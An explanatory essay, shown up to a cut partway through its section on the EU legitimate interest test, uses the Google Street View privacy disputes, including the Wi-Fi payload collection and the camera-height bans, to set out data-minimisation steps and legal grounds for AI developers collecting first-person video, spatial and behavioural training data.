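# Lessons from street mapping controversies for AI developers collecting sensor data

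## What street mapping recorded, and what AI developers now want to record

Street-level mapping means systematically photographing streets, from vehicles or on foot, and attaching position data to each picture so that people can move through the images as they would through a map. The largest example is Google Street View, launched in 2007. Its cameras recorded millions of people without their consent, and for years residents, courts and regulators argued with Google over what it could photograph, what it could keep and whose permission it needed.

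AI developers now collect sensor data to train models, and this raises many of the same questions as street mapping. Sensor data here means recordings of the physical world or of people's actions made by cameras, microphones, depth scanners, radios, vehicles or software. Most of the recordings never appear in public. Robotics companies are the obvious buyers, but suppliers say that frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, are buying too.

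### How a mapping car works

A mapping car carries a ring of cameras on its roof. An early Google rig used eight, and a later one built in-house used fifteen sensors. Every few metres, the cameras photograph every direction, and software stitches the overlapping frames from each spot into a panorama.

Each panorama needs a position, most of which comes from a satellite receiver. A wheel-speed sensor and an inertial sensor, which measures turns and acceleration, improve the accuracy. Laser scanners measure distance by timing reflected light. Google's scanners covered a half-circle in front of the car out to about 50 metres, which gave the real dimensions of the space in the photographs. The cars also had a Wi-Fi receiver that recorded the names and signal strengths of the networks they passed, because a phone that detects the same networks can later determine its location without satellites.

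Before the public sees the panoramas, software searches the pictures for faces and number plates and blurs them. Google blurs more on request. Viewers do not see the unblurred originals or the radio log, so an outsider looking at Street View can judge the photographs but not the other data collected.

### The disputes, 2007 to 2023

Street View opened on 25 May 2007 with several US cities. People soon found pictures of sunbathers, protesters outside an abortion clinic and men leaving strip clubs. All of this was visible from a public road, but people objected that a picture anyone in the world can look up differs from a passing glance. In May 2008 Google began testing face-blurring software on its images of Manhattan.

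Photographs of homes caused as much trouble as photographs of faces. Aaron and Christine Boring, a Pittsburgh couple, sued Google over photographs of their house. They lost their privacy claim but won one dollar for trespass in December 2010. In Japan, where the service opened in August 2008, the cameras were high enough to photograph over garden fences. Google's Japanese office conceded in February 2009 that it had not thought enough about privacy. That May, it lowered the cameras to 2.05 metres and promised to rephotograph the same areas.

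By then, European regulators were involved. In Britain, the campaign group Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, citing more than 200 reports from people who were recognisable in the images. Greece stopped Google's cars until the company offered further guarantees. In November 2009, the Swiss data protection commissioner announced a lawsuit over faces and number plates that the software had blurred badly or missed.

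In May 2010, Google disclosed that its cars had also stored payload data, the content of people's Wi-Fi traffic, from unencrypted networks. Austria banned the service. Google stopped work in Australia that October, after months of investigation. The Czech authority refused permission in September 2010 because of an older objection, that the cameras captured more than a person in the street would see. In Germany, 244,237 households had asked Google to blur their homes by October 2010. The company stopped photographing there in 2011, with the 20 largest cities online. Police in Bangalore halted the cars in June 2011, less than four weeks after photography began there.

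Most of these halts ended. The Czech ban lasted eight months, until Google lowered its cameras by 30 centimetres. New Australian pictures appeared in July 2011, and new Austrian ones in 2018. India allowed the service again in 2022, with two local companies as partners, and Germany got new pictures in July 2023. The length of a halt does not reliably show how strong the objection was. The Czech halt was short even though the authority had banned the service, while the much longer German gap followed Google's own decision to stop.

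### Spatial data, for world models and navigation

Spatial data, which consists of images and depth scans that record the layout of a place, is closer to what the mapping cars gathered than any other data AI developers now seek. Developers can use it in world models, which are AI models that predict or generate how an environment changes, to simulate a place and train a robot or software agent inside it. Waymo, the self-driving car company, already does something similar. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model* reports that one of Waymo's simulators runs on Google DeepMind's model Genie 3 and simulates events too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Google has also let Project Genie, the public tool built on Genie 3, use the Street View archive since May 2026.

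Text from the web is a weak substitute here because it leaves out nearly all the geometry. A paragraph about a crossroads that mentions a bakery and a tram stop will not give the height of the kerb, the width of the gap between two parked vans, or what comes into view as one turns the corner, all of which a robot needs to cross the road. Ordinary web photographs record more of the geometry, but unlike mapping imagery, few of them have an exact position or form an overlapping series along a route.

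Street images help Genie with continuity, which Jonathan Herbert, the director of Google Maps, described to The Next Web as its strength. He said a user who turns full circle sees the same street again. Genie is weaker at simulating how objects behave. In one demonstration, a character ran through a row of cacti unharmed. Still pictures of streets show very little about contact between objects, so developers turn to video of people using their hands.

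### First-person video, for robot control

A robot's controller has to turn what the robot sees into movement. *GR00T N1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes an open model for humanoid robots that takes camera images, the current state of the robot's body and an instruction in words, and returns motor commands. The web has plenty of instructions in words but practically no motor commands.

Developers can produce the missing half by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while the system logs every image and command. The data fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's and an operator's time. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, estimates that matching NVIDIA's stock of human video this way would take decades of running a fleet of robots. A camera on a person's head, chest or wrist is far cheaper. It records first-person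 (or egocentric) video, which shows roughly what a robot would see doing the same job. Figure, a US maker of humanoid robots, argues in *Project Go-Big* that its robots have a viewpoint and a way of moving close to ours, so what a model learns from a person should carry over to them.

Human video has no motor commands in it either. GR00T 2, which NVIDIA presented on 9 November 2026, gets round this by predicting both how a robot's arm will move and what its camera will see next. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the design. Video of a person pushing a part into a slot lacks the robot's arm movements, but it does show what happens next, so the model can still learn from it. NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video (roughly 92% of the total), 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500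 hours of teleoperation.

In a controlled comparison on 72 real-robot tasks, 易 reports that average progress through a task rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA increased the human video from none to the full amount. Progress includes credit for partly completed tasks, so these figures are not success rates. *Practice Makes Precise*, NVIDIA's announcement by Docca (2026), reports that the finished model averaged 71% success across 50 tasks after a single demonstration of each, and 95% after five. Those results reflect everything that went into GR00T 2, so the 72-task comparison is better evidence of the effect of human video.

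It also agrees with other results. NVIDIA had found with an earlier version, GR00T N1.7, that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video more than doubled average task completion. Figure's test is the most striking because it took place in homes the robots had never entered. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that robots running Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, across 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. A version with the same hardware and task data, but without the pretraining on human video, succeeded in 9% of trials. *HumanScale* (2026) argues that first-person human video can even outperform real-robot data for pretraining.

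Existing web video does not fully fill the gap. Much of it shows people from across a room, with the hands small or hidden. Rick Zhuang of NVIDIA told Shao (2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*) that recognising an activity is different from knowing exactly how a hand grips the tool. Some buyers now ask for wrist cameras because a head camera can miss the moment when a hand touches an object. Even with wrist cameras, video misses a good deal, including the force a seamstress applies and the feel that tells her whether the cloth is aligned.

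General-purpose models trained heavily on text and images from the web have begun to control robots directly. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a robotics benchmark, which suggests that web data are useful for this purpose. But Astra took 18.56 seconds over a single inference, while the fast version of GR00T 2 predicts an action in about 0.124 seconds, and a robot catching a slipping cup needs the faster speed. The general-purpose models may also have been trained on recordings of people, given who is said to be buying such footage. The safest reading is that web data can teach a model a lot about what to do, but developers still find recordings of people worth paying for to teach it how.

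Some frontier labs also have reason to want such footage, because they build robot controllers. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released a set of robotics models, including one that runs on the robot itself and adapts to an unfamiliar robot body with a few hours of data.

### Behavioural data, for computer-using agents

Behavioural data are records of what people do, such as keystrokes, mouse movements, driving and location trails. Their main new use is to train computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate software as a person would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing.

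The web contains many products of office work but few records of how people made them. A finished spreadsheet does not show the order in which its author built it, the wrong menu she opened first or the errors she went back to fix. A manual lists the steps but seldom shows the screen at each one. An agent has to learn from sequences that show a screen, the action taken on it and the screen that followed, and somebody has to record those. Driving logs have the same structure, with views of the road in place of screens and steering in place of mouse actions.

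Developers also have a better substitute for this type than for the others. Software is easy to copy, so an agent can practise on duplicates of real programs and produce its own records with no person in them. Human recordings are still useful for showing which tasks people actually do and what they count as a good result.

Few figures on the trade in behavioural data are public. One comes from the marketing of a supplier, Claru, whose *Training Data for Physical AI* advertises more than 10,000 hours of "game environment data" and partnerships with at least five frontier labs. Gameplay recordings are also useful for building world models, because they can pair each frame with the button the player pressed.

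### How much developers are collecting

The growth is in first-person video. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported on DreamDojo, a robot world model from NVIDIA and several universities, whose developers described its 44,000 hours of human video as the largest dataset yet for pretraining a world model. GR00T 2 used about nine times as much in November. In *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* (张, 2026), Yao Maoqing, who heads the Chinese data supplier Mifeng, said that robotics companies mostly talked about 10,000 hours in the first half of 2025, that some had reached 200,000 by the end of that year, and that customers were asking for ten million by September 2026.

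Figure's programme has the most detailed public record. The company first tried to buy footage but found that vendors could not supply enough volume or variety, so it built Index, an app that pays people to film everyday tasks. At its public launch in August 2026, the app had 264,000 downloads and more than 44,000 weekly contributors, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*. Figure then published a video of a company meeting on 22 October (date from 东方财富网's *Figure大会透露未来路线*, 2026). Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) lists the totals from that meeting as 37.5 million videos, 210,000 weekly uploaders in 112 countries and 81 minutes of new footage every second. If that last rate holds around the clock, Index takes in about 117,000 hours of footage a day.

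Others are working on the same order of magnitude:

- Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up that makes a clip-on camera weighing under 45 grams, told Shao that its network recorded more than one million hours in the first month of its platform's beta. It aims to pass ten million by March 2027. It also says that three of the top five frontier labs are customers, but declines to name them, citing confidentiality agreements.
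- JD.com, the Chinese retailer, announced in April 2026 a plan to gather ten million hours in two years with up to 600,000 people, as 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, reports. At Index's October rate, Figure would get there in under three months.
- NVIDIA holds about one million hours, O’Shei writes, and has released 100,000 of them for anyone to download.

Street View held more than 280 billion images from 110 countries in May 2026. The Next Web said no other AI lab could easily replicate that collection, but this is no longer so clear by volume alone. A million hours of video at 30 frames a second contains 108 billion frames, so Index would pass 280 billion in a little over three weeks. Successive video frames are nearly identical, and footage of people folding towels could not be used to build a street map, so the comparison shows only how quickly a recording programme can now reach a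 size that took Google almost two decades.

Reka, an AI company that published 10,000 hours of household video filmed through Claru, puts Claru's paid network at more than 100,000 people, while Claru's own page lists "10,000+ collectors". The two counts may date from different months or use different definitions, so anyone relying on a supplier's figure in a contract should ask for its date and definition.

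Buyers value variety in footage more than hours. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that one video repeated 100,000 times adds almost no useful information. Index's footage accordingly averages 373 different tasks and 116 environments per thousand hours, 张 reports. Figure has also arranged with Brookfield, a property investor with more than 100,000 homes, to capture footage across its buildings. A mapping company needs to photograph a street again only when it changes, whereas a robot developer gains from footage of every additional kitchen, workshop and hospital corridor. This affects privacy because it gives developers a reason to record indoor places that mapping cars never entered.

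### Who is in the recordings

Nearly everyone in Street View is a bystander, meaning a person who is recorded by a device that someone else controls and has no contract or account with the collector. AI training data also involve device owners, who record with their own phones, glasses or cars; paid contributors, who film or log tasks for a fee, usually as gig work; and employees, who do the same work as part of their jobs.

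| Person recorded | Spatial data | First-person video | Behavioural data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device owner | Scans a room with their own phone | Wears their own camera glasses | Uses an app or drives a car that logs their actions |
| Paid contributor | Films a set route or interior for a fee | Films chores for Index or Memories.ai | Records their screen during set tasks or games |
| Employee | Works in a warehouse while the employer scans it | Sews with a camera strapped to their head | Works at a computer that logs clicks and keystrokes |
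| Bystander | Walks past the car, or lives in the house behind | Is the child, customer or coworker in view | Wrote the message that is open on the recorded screen |

Only the bottom row falls outside a contract with the person holding the camera. A gig worker who films herself cooking can agree to terms for herself but not for the flatmate who walks into the shot, and the flatmate may never learn which company has the footage. Behavioural data include bystanders too, which is easy to forget because no camera is involved. A log of someone answering email, for example, contains the emails other people sent.

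易 describes a garment factory where nearly all the workers eventually wore head cameras for an extra 10 yuan an hour. Many of them gave little thought to where the video would go.

### Four legal terms

Regulators apply a few basic legal concepts to these recordings. The definitions below follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that has applied since 2018. Most of the Street View disputes came earlier, under national laws and an older EU directive that used much the same terms.

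*Personal data* are any information about a living person who is identifiable, either directly or by combining it with other information. Faces and number plates count. A video that shows only a pair of hands may also count if the file includes the contributor's account number or the kitchen in the background is recognisable.

The *controller* is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, and is therefore responsible for the processing. Google was the controller for Street View. In robot training, the controller can be hard to identify because an order for footage may pass through several subcontractors before it reaches the person wearing the camera, and more than one company in the chain may qualify.

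A *data protection authority* is the public regulator that enforces privacy law in a country or region. Examples include the Czech office that refused Street View in 2010 and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office.

*Purpose limitation* is the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. It affects old archives most. A company that photographed a street for a map and now wants to train a model on the picture must show that the new use is compatible with the original, or find a separate legal basis for it, such as the consent of the people pictured.

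## Deciding what the sensors may record

Purpose limitation works only if someone states a purpose before recording starts. For at least two years, Google's cars stored the content of people's Wi-Fi traffic for no purpose the company could name. One engineer had written the software that kept it, and nobody with the authority to stop him had checked. Under the GDPR's companion rule, data minimisation, a controller may collect only the personal data its purpose requires. The rule is easiest to apply before the first device goes out, while a developer can still change the hardware and the recording software.

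### How payload data got onto the cars

Google put Wi-Fi antennas on its Street View cars to map networks for its location services, a purpose unrelated to photographing streets. Patricia Kosseim, general counsel to Canada's Privacy Commissioner, testified that Google used these cars because they were already driving around (House of Commons of Canada, 2010).

Xconomy's *Google’s “Passive Sniffing” Technique May Have Paved the Way for Wi-Fi Privacy* (2010) describes two ways a car can find Wi-Fi networks. Active scanning sends a request to every access point in range, but misses any that are busy. Passive sniffing finds the busy ones too, because it picks up all the traffic on active networks. Google's cars used passive sniffing, so their antennas received the content of people's traffic along with the network names, but storing that content was a separate choice.

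In 2006, a Google engineer wrote code that stored payload data, the content of network transmissions. According to the Privacy Commissioner's preliminary findings, which appear in the House of Commons of Canada's *Mapping Privacy Protection in the Digital World* (2011), he wrote it in the 20% of working time that Google let engineers spend on their own projects, and he included payload data because he thought it might be useful to Google one day. The program already excluded content from encrypted networks, so it could also have excluded the unencrypted content that it wrote to disk in raw form. Webtorials (2012) reports that Google disabled the capture of all data frames, which carry content, in May 2010.

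The engineer discussed privacy risks in his design document, which Consumer Watchdog (2012) lists in versions from October 2006 and August 2007. In a passage that International Business Times UK's *Google Knew StreetView was Snooping on WiFi Data* quotes, he noted that the cars would log people's traffic along with enough data to work out those people's locations. He called the privacy implications "superficial" because no car would stay near one user for long and Google would not show the raw data to its users. He also left himself a to-do item to discuss privacy with Product Counsel, the in-house lawyers who reviewed Google's products.

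That discussion never happened, although Google's procedure for designing code required Product Counsel to see the design document. The procedure relied on the engineer to send the document, and he didn't. Google's review of product launches did not apply, because Google did not count the code as a consumer product.

Several colleagues could have noticed that the code collected payload data. In April 2012, Google released a copy of the report on a later investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio and telecommunications, with only people's names hidden. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe*, the engineer gave the whole Street View team his document in October 2006 and told two engineers, one of them a senior manager, that he was collecting payload data. The programme's managers said they had not read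 the document. A senior manager said he had approved it before it was written. Another engineer checked the code line by line for bugs in 2007 and said he did not notice that it captured payload data. Team members could also change the code without a manager's approval.

At least once, the engineer looked through the stored data to see which websites people visited most. He thought this might show how much they used Google's search, but he dropped the idea when a colleague on the search quality team told him it had no value. The code stayed in the software. By the time Google stopped the collection in May 2010, its cars had stored payload data in 34 countries and territories. Privacy International's *Google Street View cars capture open wifi data, fines follow* reports that they collected 600 gigabytes starting in 2007, though the Los Angeles Times dates the start to 2008.

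### How the collection came to light

German regulators were already unhappy that the cars collected network names and addresses. EDRi's *UK and Germany question the data collected by Google Street View* reports that Peter Schaar, the federal data protection commissioner, said he was "horrified" by what the cars gathered. On 27 April 2010, Google's global privacy counsel, Peter Fleischer, replied publicly that the company did not collect or store payload data. The Register's *Google's WiFi snoop* (2010) says he undoubtedly believed this. Hamburg's data protection authority then asked Google to audit the stored data, and the audit found payload data. Google stopped the cars on 7 May and corrected its statement that month.

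Google said at first that it had collected mostly fragments, since the cars were moving and their receivers changed channel five times a second. Johannes Caspar, the Hamburg commissioner, said he had only Google's word for this until he could inspect a hard drive, as ABA Journal's *Google in Potential Showdown Over Wi-Fi Data Debacle* reports. Google initially refused to hand one over, citing German telecommunications law, according to the BBC's *Google is 'close' to handing over German wi-fi data*. Google had not analysed the disks, so it did not know what was on them either. eWeek's *Google Street View Captured Whole Passwords, E-Mails, URLs* reports that in October, after outside regulators had examined the data, the company conceded that it included some entire emails and passwords.

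The argument that the receivers collected only fragments of data was weak. At 10 megabits a second, a receiver that spends a fifth of a second on a channel can pick up 250 kilobytes, enough for dozens of short emails.

The Canadian findings describe the contents of the collected data in the most detail. Two technical experts from the Privacy Commissioner's office examined the Canadian data at Google's headquarters in July 2010. Their automated search found 787 email headers and 678 phone numbers, although some of the matches may have been false. They checked only five examples of each type by hand, to avoid reading more of anyone's correspondence than necessary. They found complete emails, a username and password that someone had emailed to others, and a list of named people with their addresses, phone numbers and medical conditions. They found no credit card numbers but could not rule them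 out.

### Mistake, careless error or deliberate design

Google called the collection a mistake. It told the Canadian investigators that it had never intended to use payload data, that only the engineer had taken an interest in his program, and that he had not mentioned the payload code to his manager. The Privacy Commissioner called his failure to send the design document to Product Counsel a "careless error". She also found the testing inadequate, because a second engineer had checked only that the code had no bugs and did not interfere with Street View's normal work. She could not determine whether one person had made a mistake or staff generally knew too little about privacy.

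The FCC used stronger language, attributing the collection to "a deliberate software design decision by one of the Google employees". *Google Street View Pursued Wardriving By Design* (Schwartz, 2012) quotes this passage from the full report.

These accounts mostly agree. The engineer meant to store payload data, and there is little sign that the company had decided to. The clearest conflict is over who knew, since the FCC found that he had told a senior manager. The FCC is the better authority on that point because it had design documents and emails and interviewed five Google employees. The Canadians found no Google representatives available in Mountain View to answer their questions, so they had to rely on written answers and a video call with Google's lawyers. They are the better authority on what the data contained, because the FCC relied on Google's own statements about that, according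 to EPIC's *FCC Investigation of Google Street View*. Neither heard from the engineer, who declined to testify to the FCC, citing his right against self-incrimination.

EPIC, a US privacy campaign group, goes further than the evidence when it concludes from the full report that Google intercepted the data intentionally, for business purposes. Many people had access to the document and the code, but the only known attempt to use the data failed. There is still reason to doubt the staff's denials, because the FCC accused Google of withholding an email in which the engineer discussed his review of payload data with a senior manager.

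The Laboratorium's *Google's Wardriving* (2012) puts most of the blame on the managers, who approved a document without reading it and never checked that the talk with the lawyers had happened. This is the most useful reading for anyone running a collection programme, because the managers failed at their job whether or not they knew about the payload data.

### What 30 or 40 centimetres changed

The disputes over camera height also came from a decision Google made before the cars set out, though they involved no hidden code. Google's cameras in Japan stood about 2.45 metres high until the company lowered them to 2.05 metres.

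For example, someone sitting in a garden might have their head 1.2 metres off the ground, behind a 1.8-metre fence that is three metres from the camera. A camera mounted at a height of 2.45 metres captures the person's head if they are more than about 2.8 metres behind the fence. At a height of 2.05 metres, it captures their head only if they are more than 7.2 metres behind the fence, which is further back than many city gardens go.

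Even the lowered camera is above almost everyone's eye level, so it still captures slightly more than a pedestrian would see, but lowering it by 30 centimetres was enough to end the Czech ban. Blurring faces would not have resolved the complaint in either country, because people objected to the view into private space as well as to being recognised. Because Google changed the height after launch, it also had to photograph the Japanese streets twice.

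### A procedure for deciding

A developer can avoid most of these failures by working through five steps before collection begins.

Developers should start by listing every field the device can capture. They should base the list on the hardware and the recording software, because a product plan covers only what people intend to collect. In June 2009, Jonathan Lister, the head of Google Canada, assured a parliamentary committee that Street View had no need to see inside buildings and that doing so was "not in the product definition". By then, Google's cars had been picking up Wi-Fi traffic from inside Canadians' homes for more than two months. A list for the Wi-Fi receiver would have included network name, hardware address, signal strength and message content, and a manager could have read it in a minute.

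The next step is to write down what each field is for. Canada's private-sector privacy law requires a company to identify its purpose by the time it collects personal information, and to collect only what it needs for that purpose. The Privacy Commissioner reasoned that since Google could identify no purpose for the payload data, it could not have limited its collection to what a purpose required. "Might be useful later" doesn't limit collection either, since it would justify recording anything.

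AI developers have a better case for keeping extra data than Google had. A general-purpose model may benefit from data whose value nobody predicted, and a developer that discards the sound from its videos cannot get it back. But a pilot can often show whether a type of data is useful, by training one small model with it and one without it. Large programmes can also recover quickly if they leave out something useful. A developer collecting as fast as Figure's Index app could start recording the missing data and have a large stock of it within a day. The argument for keeping more is strongest for recordings that are hard to repeat, such as those of a rare surgical operation.

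Developers should discard data that has no purpose before the device stores it. The safest option is to leave the sensor out. The next safest is a collection method that receives less data, such as active scanning, followed by software that drops unneeded fields before writing to disk. Deleting data after it has been stored can be slow. By 9 December 2010, seven months after discovering the payload data, Google had deleted it for only five of the 34 countries and territories involved. Google still held the Canadian data because it was checking whether the law required it to keep the data as evidence.

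Someone outside the team should sign the list of fields the sensors may record. Google's launch review covered only consumer products, and a lab with a similar rule could miss its training data, since a dataset that never leaves the company is not a product either. The reviewer should not have to wait for an engineer to send the paperwork. It is safer if the release process prevents any device from receiving recording software without a signed list and requires a new signature for any change to the fields. Alma Whitten, whom Google made its director of privacy after the affair, told the Canadian committee that individual engineers should never make these judgements alone. Google also said it would require a privacy design document for every engineering project and add independent internal audits.

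The final step is to compare samples of the stored data with the list. One check is for fields that are not on the list, which would have found Google's payload data quickly. The other is for unwanted content in permitted fields, since an approved video file can still contain a conversation nobody meant to record. Small samples are poor at finding rare content. If a tester opens 300 random clips and finds no speech, up to about 1% of all clips could still contain some (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). Google described its payload data as a minuscule share of what the cars collected, so a spot check of content alone could easily have missed it. A good model is the Canadian experts' method of searching all the files automatically, then opening only a few matches to confirm what they are.

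### The procedure applied to a head-mounted camera

Suppose a developer wants first-person video to teach a robot to load a dishwasher and fold laundry. Contributors wear a camera that also has a microphone, a depth sensor and radios for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite positioning. A reasonable first list of what to record might look like this.

| Field | Purpose for these tasks | What else it records | Decision |
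|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Shows the hands, the objects and the order of steps | Faces, screens, letters, family photographs | Keep, with the lens tilted towards the hands and recording on only during the task |
| Sound | None yet | Conversations, phone calls, television | Switch the microphone off |
| Depth | Measures distances to hands and objects | The size and layout of the home | Keep readings within 1.5 metres and drop the rest |
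| Nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices | None | The home's location, neighbours' networks, visitors' phones | Use these radios only to upload, and log nothing they detect |
| Satellite position | None | The contributor's address | Switch off, and ask for the country at sign-up |
| Time and device number | Puts frames in order and links a clip to its contributor for payment | The household's daily routine | Store time from the start of the clip, and replace the device number with a random clip number |

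The team is most likely to argue over sound. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 has no audio input, so a developer training a similar model would have no use for sound. But a robot could use the click of a dishwasher catch to detect that the door has shut, and that use is worth testing in a pilot, perhaps with contributors who live alone. If the team only wants a description of each task, contributors can type one afterwards.

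The depth limit also depends on the purpose. A robot arm needs only the distances within its reach, while a world model needs the whole room, so a developer that wants both should write two lists rather than apply the broader one to every recording. The Wi-Fi entry is the closest to Google's error, because the camera needs Wi-Fi to upload its files and its software may log surrounding networks by default, even if nobody on the project asked for that. Anyone with that log and a database like the one Google's cars were building could work out where the contributor lives.

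Video is harder to limit than Wi-Fi traffic. Software could drop Wi-Fi payload data without losing the network names because the payload travelled in separate frames. A single video image can show a hand on the worktop, a bank letter and a child, and no field can be removed to leave only the hand. The position of the camera can keep some private detail out of the picture, as lowering it did in Japan. A wrist camera will probably also take in less of the room than one on the head, and lower resolution can make letters and screens unreadable. Each of these choices may remove information the model needs, since a robot that has to find the laundry basket must see across the room. Any private detail that remains has to be handled after recording, for example by blurring.

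### How failure at this step shows

When a company hasn't properly decided what its sensors may record, the most public sign is that it corrects its own account of what it collects, as Google did less than three weeks after Fleischer's denial. That correction suggests that the people answering regulators had no reliable list of the data being collected. Less visible signs inside a company include a privacy question still marked "to do" after the devices have gone out, a data field justified by possible future use, and an approval dated before the document it approves. The problem is unlikely to show up in storage bills, because the most sensitive data may take up very little space.

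An outside reviewer can ask for the signed list and the latest sample test, and compare their dates with the date of the first recording. If the list was signed after the first recording, the developer started collecting data before anyone had decided what it should collect.

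## Finding a legal ground for recording people who never agreed

Collecting only a few data fields limits what a camera records about people, but bystanders still usually appear in the images. The developer can't ask most of them for consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be informed and given through a clear act, so walking into a camera's view does not count.

The developer therefore needs a justification other than consent, and the kind depends on the country. In the United States, recording is generally lawful unless a specific rule forbids it. In the European Union, the GDPR requires anyone using personal data to have one of six legal grounds, including consent. For bystanders, companies usually rely on legitimate interest, which allows the use if it is necessary for that interest and people's rights do not outweigh it.

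### Boring v. Google

The Borings, the Pittsburgh couple who won one dollar from Google, had a private driveway about 1,000 feet long, which they said was clearly marked with a "No Trespassing" sign. According to Tort Talk's *Third Circuit Court of Appeals Addresses Invasion of Privacy Suit Against Google* (2010), they alleged that a Google driver ignored the sign and that Google published photographs of their house and swimming pool.

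In January 2010, a federal appeals court rejected a privacy claim against Google over Street View photographs. The judges wrote that "no person of ordinary sensibilities" would suffer shame or mental harm because a vehicle entered an ungated driveway and photographed the view (MediaPost, *Google Scores Partial Victory In Street View Lawsuit*). The trespass claim survived because Pennsylvania law treats any unauthorised entry onto land as a trespass, even without proof of damage (Harvard Law School, *Third Circuit allows trespass suit against Google*). But the court ruled out punitive damages, which left only a token sum. Singer (2010), in *Google trespass on private road to photograph home garners $1 in damages*, contrasts this with a Wisconsin case in which a company had to pay $100,000 for a deliberate trespass.

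The case is of limited use as a ruling about public places because the car was on private land, the judges asked how offensive the intrusion was, and they marked their opinion as not precedential. It still suggests how an American court would treat an ordinary mapping car. If driving past a sign to photograph a house did not invade the owners' privacy, photographing the same house from the road would be even easier to defend.

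Trespass law also does little to restrain AI developers. It protects whoever occupies the land, so a guest filmed in someone else's kitchen cannot rely on it, and a contributor who films in her own home is not trespassing. The guest would need a privacy claim, which is likely to succeed only if the recording is much more intrusive than a picture of a house, as footage from a bathroom would be.

### Where American law does require consent

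Some states have stricter rules for biometric data, which are body measurements that can identify a person. The best known, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's hand or face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

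The Illinois law imposes duties once software measures a face in a photograph; it does not treat an ordinary photograph as biometric data. A developer that only finds faces in order to blur them is therefore safer than one that measures them well enough to recognise the same person twice. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled on a suit by a man who had no Facebook account but whose friends had posted pictures of him there. The court held that the law protects non-users too, but he lost because Facebook could not have identified him from the face data it created.

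Hands could cause more trouble for robotics companies, many of which extract the position of every finger joint from first-person video. It is unclear whether this counts as a scan of hand geometry. Companies can ask contributors to sign a release as a precaution, but they have no practical way to get one from a customer who is filmed reaching for her change.

Separate rules govern recording speech. Federal law and most states allow a recording if one participant in the conversation agrees to it, while about a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, require everyone's agreement for private conversations. A contributor who records her own chat with a friend satisfies the one-participant rule. If her microphone also picks up a conversation at the next table, none of its participants has agreed. That recording may be illegal even where one participant's agreement is enough, if the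 speakers could reasonably expect that no one was recording them. (The same federal law covers the interception of network traffic, which became important in the litigation over Google's Wi-Fi data.) A developer that has no use for sound can avoid this problem by switching off the microphone.

### May a company record whatever a person can see from the street?

The American default fits a common argument for street mapping. Anyone may look around on a public street and, without permission, remember what they saw or describe it to a friend. On this argument, a photograph is only a more accurate memory, so a company may record whatever a person could see from the street.

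This argument has considerable force. If photographers needed permission from everyone in the frame, street photography and most news footage would be impossible, and a police officer could veto a recording of his own misconduct. The weak step is the claim that a photograph is only a better memory. In Japan and the Czech Republic, Google's cameras stood higher than a person's eyes, so even the view differed from what a passerby would have seen. The larger differences between a photograph and a memory arise after the picture is taken.

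A passer-by sees a few people and forgets nearly all of them. If 1% of the 210,000 people who upload to Figure's Index app each week filmed for one hour in a place where 20 strangers pass, they would record 42,000 strangers a week, or about 2.2 million a year, counting anyone filmed twice as two. The risk comes from one company holding all this footage, which it can keep for years and search, rather than from scale alone. With face recognition, the company could connect a woman's visit to a clinic on Tuesday with her evening in a bar on Friday, which no passer-by could do. Software can also identify her later in footage that was anonymous when it was recorded.

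The best-known account of why this matters is *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), by Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology. She argues that people expect information to move in ways that suit the setting, rather than sorting it simply into public and private. Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on whom it is about, what kind of information it is, who passes it on, who receives it and on what terms. A flow that breaks the norms of its setting is a privacy problem even if the information was never secret.

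A customer in a café, for example, accepts that the people around her can see whom she is meeting. She can see them too, and they will probably forget her. If a head camera sends the same scene to a robotics company, the information about her is the same, but it goes to a stranger she cannot see, which stores it and may resell it. The public-place argument is based only on the kind of information, so it doesn't account for the change in who receives it and on what terms.

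One difficulty for Nissenbaum is that norms change. Street View shocked people in 2007 and is now part of ordinary life, so a company might hope to make any recording acceptable by doing it for long enough. She answers that breaking a norm only creates a presumption against a new practice. Its defenders can overcome that presumption by showing that the new practice serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. A developer of robots for disabled people would have to show this, and might well be able to.

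One objection to Street View is weaker for AI training because nobody publishes the footage. A neighbour cannot look up a picture of the customer, and a model that learns to lift cups may retain nothing about her. But the raw footage still exists, and people may change how they behave because they think they are on camera. *Smart glasses*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, predicts that constant doubt about whether someone is recording will produce a permanent form of self-censorship. That harm would be hard to measure, but it does not depend on anyone misusing the footage.

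European law does not let developers record people just because they are in a public place. Switzerland's highest court rejected that justification for Street View in 2012, and under the GDPR people on a public street still have rights over footage in which they can be identified. Being in public view is one factor in a wider test of whether the recording is lawful.

### The legitimate interest test, applied to a café

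The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained how the test applies to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority requested the opinion because national regulators had no common position. It covers AI models in general and leaves individual cases to the authorities, so applying it to head cameras takes some judgement.

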